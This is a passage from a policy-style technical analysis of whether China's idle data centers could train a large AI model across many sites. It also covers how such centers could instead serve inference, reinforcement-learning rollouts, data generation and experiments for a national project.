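| China Telecom | 1,024 | 175 billion | 120 km | 800 Gb/s per wavelength | Over 95% |
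| China Telecom | 1,024 | 177 billion | 500 km | 3,200 Gb/s | 97–99% |
| China Unicom | Not given | Not given | 300 km | Less than 1/16 of the cards' combined network speed | Over 95% |
| China Mobile | Not given | 70 billion | Not given | 800 Gb/s Ethernet | Over 98% |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 24 | 101 billion | Over 2,000 km | Not given | 89–98% |
| Di-PS | Up to 10,112 | 100 billion | Not given | 10–25 Gb/s | About 94% |

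The last column compares training speed but not the quality of the trained models. This matters little for the telecom trials, because ordinary data and pipeline parallelism carry out the same calculation wherever the cards are. Di-PS changes the calculation, so the quality of the models it trains needs to be tested separately from its speed.

China Telecom's link in the 500-kilometer trial was at least 128 times as fast as those in Di-PS. At that speed, the gradients of the Di-PS model would take less than a second to send. A project could afford such lines between three large campuses. Providing them to 50 local centers, each with a few hundred usable cards, would be a poor use of money, because the centers can use ordinary lines if they exchange data less often.

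周 and colleagues describe their own small test in more detail, and its results were sensitive to the setup. They used 24 of Nvidia's H20 cards, which were designed for the Chinese market. A training step took 60.7 seconds at one site. When they split the job over more than 2,000 kilometers, it took 68.4 seconds, which is 89 percent of the single-site speed. Sending data during the calculation cut the time to 64.4 seconds. With a batch about four times as large, the distant sites reached 98 percent of single-site speed.

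With so few cards, these steps last a minute or more, which gives the exchanges plenty of time to finish. Thousands of cards would complete a step of similar size in under a second, so the high percentages can't predict how the same method would perform in a large run.

Two further results apply to runs of any size. When the researchers added other traffic to the line, speed fell by 60 percent, but it recovered almost completely once they reserved capacity for the training job. When they limited another line to 0.4 Gb/s, each step took 185 seconds. An organizer would need lines with guaranteed capacity, because even a shared line that is usually fast could stall the job at busy hours.

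### When the centers have different owners

According to 周 and colleagues, none of the earlier Chinese trials had combined centers with different owners, and engineers had set up most of them by hand. Their own trial used scheduling software to connect clusters with separate management systems. During one test, another user took the cards in Qingyang after the software had offered them but before the job started. The job ran only after the researchers agreed to push out lower-priority work.

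Their software also requires all the centers to release their cards if one takes its own back for a more important customer. That is sensible for a company's three-day job, but it would let any one of 50 owners stop a national run. The contracts would have to forbid owners from taking cards back during the run, or the training method would have to continue without the missing center.

Smaller incompatibilities also take time to fix. Each center planned its internal network independently, so two centers may use the same addresses for different machines. In the white paper, a virtual network placed over both centers solves this. Someone still has to install and maintain it at every site, and the staff of many idle centers have never run a large job.

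周 and colleagues' system is for companies that adapt existing models on a few dozen cards. They think a developer of a very large model would instead use at most three centers, preferably in the same city, with the same owner and the same chips.

### Why mixed chips slow a shared job

Different chips calculate at different speeds. If one center is twice as fast as another and both get equal shares of each batch, the faster one sits idle half the time and the pair runs at two-thirds of its combined speed. Giving the faster center twice as much text fixes this, as long as both speeds stay constant.

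Differences in memory and software cause more trouble. A layer that fits on one card may be too large for another. Each maker also supplies its own library for sending data between cards, and the libraries may not work together. Purple Mountain gets around this by copying the data from the cards to ordinary memory and having the server's processor send it. Guo adds that makers divide their hardware into units of different sizes, which makes it hard to match the pieces of a job.

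Zhou (周) and colleagues ran one job on a mix of 24 H20s and four of Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 150s. Adding the four Tiangai cards to the H20s increased the number of cards by 17 percent and the job's speed by 11 percent. They also mention a mixed-chip run over 1,500 kilometers by the Shanghai AI laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom, but complain that the industry publishes few details of such work.

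DiLoCo and its successors avoid most of these problems. Each center uses one kind of chip internally and sends only finished parameters, whose format doesn't depend on the hardware. Centers that exchange a file every half hour don't need to be one seamless system, which Tom's Hardware was right to say Nvidia and Huawei cards don't fit into. The nine clusters in Di-PS had cards with peak speeds from about 220 to 510 teraFLOPS.

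Uneven speed remains a problem, because a slow center's update may be based on an old version of the model. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a simple method that didn't wait for slower clusters failed to produce a working model when the clusters' speeds differed. Their own method, which compares each update with earlier ones and rejects those that look abnormal, kept working with speed differences of up to 200 percent. When speeds differed by more than a hundredfold, however, it rejected many updates from the slowest clusters, wasting the electricity used to compute them.

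Google's test with two generations of its TPU chips shows that a short wait can help. The slowest group was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation.

| Rule for the coordinator | Share of time in useful work | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Update when any group is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
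| Update when any group is ready, after a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Both chips came from one company and used the same software. Cards from a minor Chinese maker would also need working training code for the chosen model, and the coordinator can't supply that. The pool would still have to leave out chips that can't train the model reliably on their own.

### How often 50 centers would all be working

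If each of 50 centers works 99 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them are working at a given moment is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

A method that needs every center would run for about 54 of 90 days, but only 7 days at 95 percent availability. The actual figure would also depend on shared faults, since one broken cable or regional power cut could stop several centers at once.

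The failure records from Di-PS help show which rate is realistic. The nine clusters had 41 failures in 33 days, and recovery took about 71 minutes on average. A newly built cluster of 2,176 cards had 31 of the failures. At the average recovery time, it was available about 95 percent of the time, and the other eight were available more than 99.8 percent. Many idle centers would resemble the new cluster, because nobody has yet run their hardware hard for weeks and replaced the faulty parts.

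If the 19,000 idle cards failed as often as the cards in the new cluster, the pool would have about eight failures a day. A job that stopped for 71 minutes after each failure would run about 71 percent of the time. With each failure, it would also lose the work done since its last save.

With a fault-tolerant training method, the run loses only the centers that fail. If each of 50 centers were available 99 percent of the time, an average of 49.5 would be working, and at least 48 would be working almost 99 percent of the time. Even at 95 percent availability, the average would be 47.5.

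*Decoupled DiLoCo* reports a harsher test, in which Google's engineers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so that some chip failed every half minute or so. Ordinary training that could drop broken machines spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for training split among eight independent groups of chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions scored about as well as one trained without failures.

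The coordinator is another weak point. In Di-PS, the main control server failed once and took 44 minutes to recover. The clusters kept training separately during that time, so the failure delayed one exchange but did not stop the run.

Training methods that let centers join and leave mid-run could also use some of the capacity that the central estimate leaves out. Half of the remaining idle time in that estimate was on cards that are free only at certain hours. Google tested this pattern by adding temporary groups of machines during training. When the extra groups quadrupled capacity for part of the run, Google's method finished in 62 percent of the normal time, while ordinary training needed 80 percent. When they added only 25 percent, ordinary training became slower, because bringing in the new machines took more time than they saved.

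If all the part-time cards could join, the central estimate would double to about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. The real gain would be smaller, since a center with a few free cards at odd hours can't hold a copy of a large model.

### The trial that is still missing

For the central estimate, subtracting 6 percent for exchanges and 5 percent for outages leaves about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. These losses are small compared with the earlier deductions for unsuitable chips and small centers. The greater uncertainties are how much a model learns when dozens of weak centers train it separately, and whether their owners can keep the run going.

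Beijing could test this fairly cheaply, since renting 400 cards from each of 20 centers for 30 days, at 5 yuan per card-hour, would cost about 29 million yuan. A useful trial would include several owners, at least two chip families and the centers' existing network lines. It should also rely on the centers' own staff, because visiting experts would hide the staff's limited expertise, which is one of the main weaknesses.

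The organizers could begin by training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which would take the 20 centers about a day at an MFU of 30 percent. They could repeat the run with 5, 10 and 20 centers, and also train the same model on one ordinary cluster. With the data and total computing held constant, any difference in loss would come from splitting up the work. They could spend the rest of the month on one longer run to test how the centers handle failures and repairs, and whether the owners are willing not to interfere with their cards.

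The most useful result would be how much extra computing the scattered centers need to match the single cluster's loss. If they need 10 percent more, the pool keeps most of its value. If they need twice as much, the pool's 1.25 × 10^25 operations are equivalent to about 6 × 10^24 on a single cluster, less than a third of a GPT-4 run.

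## What idle centers could do for a national project without joint training

Besides pretraining a model, a laboratory tests ideas, prepares training data, and refines and evaluates the model. A single small center can do much of this other work. A national project could therefore pretrain in a few large clusters and send other work to the idle centers. This would avoid the main difficulty of training across 50 sites, which is that centers have to wait for one another.

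### Taking over inference and fine-tuning

Suppose a large cluster spends its time answering chatbot requests. Its owner could send the requests to idle centers and give the cluster to the project. If the idle cards are half as fast, replacing 10,000 cards for 90 days takes:

10,000 × 2,160 hours × 2 = 43.2 million idle card-hours

That is 20,000 cards working around the clock, or about 7 percent of the 274,000 full-time cards implied by the 2025 card-hour data.

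The idle cards must also be available when demand peaks. If the cluster's average load is half its peak load, the replacement takes only 21.6 million card-hours but still needs 20,000 cards at the busiest time of day, so cards that are free only at night don't help meet that peak.

An idle card's speed also depends on the job, and in inference memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three cards in use in China. The BI-V150 is Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 150, and the A910X is probably a Huawei Ascend chip. The last column is calculated from memory speed alone.

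| Card | Peak speed (teraFLOPS) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Cost per hour | Cards needed to replace 10,000 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 800 | $0.22 | 41,900 |
| A910X | 313 | 1,935 | $0.67 | 17,300 |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | $2.00 | 10,000 |

The BI-V150 has a tenth of the H800's peak speed but almost a quarter of its memory bandwidth, so it is a much better substitute for inference than for training. Even 41,900 of them would cost less than half as much per hour as the H800s.

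Software for running models is also easier to provide than software for training them. CAICT describes a power company's pool of 1,000 Chinese cards that runs more than 140 models as accurately as Nvidia hardware. Ordinary network lines are enough, as long as chat users are within about 50 milliseconds of the center.

Moving fine-tuning to idle centers would free less capacity. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes a 10,000-card cluster just over an hour, so the owner would have to move about 1,800 such jobs to free the cluster for 90 days.

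Substitution fails if the large cluster is already busy with pretraining, which the idle centers can't take over. It also fails if the inference cards are spread over several sites or lack a fast internal network, because freeing them doesn't produce a training cluster. The project would also have to compete for the idle cards. Xie Rendong, deputy general manager of Tencent Financial Cloud, said in November that demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global.

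### Making attempts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a checker scores the attempts, and a training cluster adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is a form of inference, and separate sites can do it without contacting one another. They send text to the training cluster and receive a new version of the model after each adjustment.

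*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with a 32-billion-parameter model. One central cluster did the training, while volunteers' machines around the world made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems per round. Sending the 62-gigabyte model to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, at about 0.6 Gb/s. The machines kept working with a slightly older version during the transfer, so the training cluster, which needed about 22 minutes per round, was rarely idle.

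The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as many operations as the training cluster. If a national project split 10,000 cards for reinforcement learning in the same proportion, about 8,200 would generate attempts, and 16,400 idle cards with half the speed could replace them.

The model improved only a little. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the limited improvement partly to their starting model, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Their larger models also became unstable as training went on, and the test runs eventually collapsed.

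*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 87.5 minutes to travel between two of Amazon's cloud regions. But each round of adjustments changes only about 1 percent of the stored numbers, because most adjustments are too small to register in the usual 16-bit format. Neighboring values near 0.5 are about 0.004 apart in that format, while a typical adjustment is around a millionth. The training cluster keeps a more precise copy in which small adjustments add up, and the 16-bit number changes only when the total crosses a rounding boundary.

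In tests by Jiang and colleagues, sending only the changed numbers made transfers 12 to 40 times faster. At that rate, the 87.5 minutes would fall to about two to seven minutes. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions, over links like the 1 to 10 Gb/s lines between cloud providers. Its system came within 9 percent of the speed of a single well-connected data center. Pretraining benefits much less from this method because its adjustments are roughly 100 times larger.

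The test by Li, Nie and colleagues, who work at the Chinese model company StepFun and a Beijing university, most closely resembles the conditions at the idle centers. They put the three types of card in the table above in separate clusters joined by a 20 Gb/s link. All three types made attempts, but only the H800s did the training. Assigning long attempts to the cards with fast memory and short ones to the cheaper cards raised output by up to 48 percent over the best competing method. The mixed-card tests used a model of only 8 billion parameters, but they show that cards from a minor Chinese brand can do useful work alongside Nvidia's.

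Dividing the work this way also saves money. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that generating text cost about 2.7 times as much on Nvidia's H800 as on its weaker H20, while training cost about 3.1 times as much on the H20.

The American company Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2, with GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Ruan and colleagues put the model at 1.04 trillion parameters. The ordinary processors ran hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines in which the model could write and test programs. Some of China's thousands of ordinary data centers could run similar virtual machines for a national project.

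Mixed hardware also risks creating mismatches between inference and training. Composer 2 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and small rounding differences can make the inference software use different parameters from the training software. The model is then trained on an attempt it would not have made when run by the training software. Cursor solved this by recording which parameters were used during inference and using the same ones in training. In a pool with several chip brands, engineers would have to check each brand for such differences.

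The training cluster can also run short of attempts. *RLBoost* (2025) describes this happening when attempts come from rented machines that their owners can reclaim at any time. If too few machines are available, the expensive training cards sit idle. A national project would need spare sites, or would have to run some of the attempts on the training cluster.

### Writing training data

Idle centers could also rewrite web pages as explanations, tables or exercises for pretraining. Each center would take a batch of pages, work on it alone and send back the text. Jobs like this can run whenever power and cards are available.

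Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared methods of generating training text in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They generated more than a trillion tokens, trained small models on the results and averaged the models' scores on 12 tests. When a 1-billion-parameter model rewrote text as mathematics problems, the average score was 15.3. When a model 27 times as large did the rewriting, the score was 14.8, so weak cards with little memory are good enough for this kind of rewriting.

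The rewriting instructions mattered more than the size of the model that did the rewriting. The best ordinary web dataset scored 13.8, and only one of the eight older rewriting methods clearly beat it. The largest model trained on the rewritten text had 6.2 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a frontier model.

This work needs surprisingly little computing. Assume that a 1-billion-parameter model reads a trillion tokens and writes another trillion, at two operations per parameter and token, and that the cards achieve 5 percent of a 320-teraFLOPS peak:

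2 × 1 billion × 2 trillion ÷ (0.05 × 3.2 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69,000 card-hours

A center of 100 PFLOPS could finish writing the data in nine days. Using a model with 30 billion active parameters would take 30 times as long, but would still use less than 0.1 percent of the idle card-hours in 2025. Almost any center with working software could do this work, but it would occupy only a few of them.

### Running small experiments and evaluations

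Experiments could absorb far more capacity. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training of released models took 9.6 percent of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

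If Z.ai could move a third of that other work to idle centers, it would free up more than twice what it spends on final training. Denain and Wu's figures don't show how much of the work is small enough to move, and some of it consists of trial runs that need a large cluster themselves.

The tests by Niklaus and colleagues are typical small experiments. Each trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, using 64 H100s. At 320 teraFLOPS per card and an MFU of 30 percent, each test would take about 440 card-hours, or seven hours on 64 cards. The 19,000 cards in the central estimate could run about 1,000 such tests a day, probably more than any laboratory has good ideas for. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would keep a center with 380 free cards busy for 19 days, so that is near the practical limit for an experiment at one small center.

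Evaluations are easier still. Each center runs the finished model on a set of test questions and returns the answers. Comparisons between versions of the model are fairest if every version runs on the same type of card.

Results from experiments on data or model design carry over fairly well from one type of chip to another. Results on speed, number formats or network faults don't, so the project has to run those experiments on the cluster that will do the pretraining. The idle centers' cards also need working training software. Secrecy is another obstacle, since a laboratory would have to send its unpublished methods to dozens of centers whose staff it doesn't know.

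Cheap cards alone won't attract this work. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies, according to Denain and Wu, so it could have tried the idle local centers already. Researchers who start dozens of jobs a day need every site to accept the same code and return results in the same form. The project would have to provide and support software that makes this possible.

### Moving the cards to one site

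Moving the cards to one site would solve the problems of distance and small size. Under the earlier central estimates for chip suitability and round-the-clock availability, about 55,000 cards would be usable. Together they could do about 4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times the central estimate for training across separate centers.

The table gives rough requirements for moving 10,000 cards from 26 centers, assuming eight cards per server, one network port per card and a common three-layer network of 64-port switches.

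| Part | What the new site needs | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Packing, transport, installation and testing of 1,250 servers | 1–2 months |
| Network | About 780 switches and 30,000 links | 2–6 months |
| Power | About 8 megawatts for the servers, 11 with cooling and other losses | None in a finished hall; a year or more in a new one |
| Cooling | Air or liquid cooling that matches the servers | None to 6 months |

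Old switches from 26 small centers would be a poor basis for the new network, because each center chose its own model and speed. Cooling can also limit the choice of site. CAICT reports that liquid cooling at a China Mobile center in Suzhou cut the energy used for cooling by 50 to 60 percent, but air-cooled servers would have to be converted to use it.

If the 5.1 billion yuan for the planned center in Qingyang covers space for all 100,000 cards but not the cards themselves, building space for 10,000 cards would cost 510 million yuan, or 51,000 yuan per card. Renting 10,000 cards where they stand costs 108 million yuan for 90 days at 5 yuan per card-hour. Moving cards for one run therefore makes little sense unless a finished hall is available. The half-empty hall in Huxiu's western computing park might be suitable if its power and cooling are ready.

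There is little evidence that anyone is moving idle cards on a large scale. The high resale prices that Guo reports suggest an active market for the best used cards, but those are seldom idle. No documented case has surfaced of a Chinese authority gathering cards from failed centers at one site. Moving cards also wouldn't fix bad software, and 10,000 cards from five makers would still form five small clusters even if they were in one building.

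### Taking over the large clusters instead

It would be simpler for the state to commandeer clusters that already work. A run of 10^26 operations would need slightly more than half of Huawei's Horinger campus for 90 days, based on Cottier and Bye's central estimate of the campus's size. The state could instead use 13 of the country's 42 or more large clusters, if each had only the minimum 10,000 cards, but it would then have to train across 13 sites.

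The work this would displace depends on the cluster. Suppose 10,000 cards, each with a peak speed of 320 teraFLOPS, serve a model with 30 billion active parameters and achieve 5 percent of that peak. They would produce about 230 billion tokens a day, less than 0.2 percent of the 140 trillion that China processed daily in March 2026. Users nationally would hardly notice the loss, but the cluster's own customers could suddenly lose their service.

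The state would do more damage by taking a training cluster, because the national model would then advance at the expense of other Chinese models. China Telecom uses a pool of 10,000 Chinese cards in Shanghai to develop its trillion-parameter Xingchen models, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a cluster of similar size, according to CAICT. Idle centers could run some of the experiments displaced from clusters like these, but not the pretraining.

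The best plan is probably for the state to clear a large cluster used mainly for inference and give its customers idle cards elsewhere. Inference doesn't need large centers or excellent internal networks, so fewer of the earlier deductions apply. If 40 percent of the idle capacity has suitable chips, that share equals about 110,000 cards. Moving inference work to those cards would free enough capacity in large clusters for about 8 × 10^25 training operations in 90 days, or 4 × 10^25 if half of the idle hours come at the wrong time of day. That is about three to six times the 1.4 × 10^25 that the idle cards could contribute by training directly.

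The customers would have to agree to move or accept compensation, and someone would have to adapt their software. Experiments and reinforcement-learning attempts avoid these problems because they are the project's own work. Large companies may prefer to run these attempts on their own spare inference cards, as *ROSE* (2026) proposes, because their engineers already know the hardware.

### Which use fits which center

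An organizer should first check whether a center's software can run current models, because a center that can't is useless for any of these jobs. The card counts below assume cards about as fast as an A100.

| Free cards | Chips and software | Connection | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Can't run current models | Any | None until the software works |
| Fewer than 300 | Can run models but not train them | About 1 Gb/s; delay doesn't matter | Writing training data, evaluations |
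| 300–1,000 | Can run models but not train them | Within 50 ms of users | Inference that frees a larger cluster |
| 300–1,000 | Can run models but not train them | 1–10 Gb/s, far from users | Reinforcement-learning attempts |
| 64–1,000 | Can train models reliably | About 1 Gb/s; delay doesn't matter | Small experiments, fine-tuning |
| 1,000–10,000 | Can train models reliably | 10 Gb/s or more | Larger experiments, attempts with very large models |
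| More than 10,000 of one type | Can train models reliably, with a fast internal network | Any | Pretraining |
| Any number | Sought-after cards in a center with poor power or cooling | Any | Sale, or a move to a finished hall |
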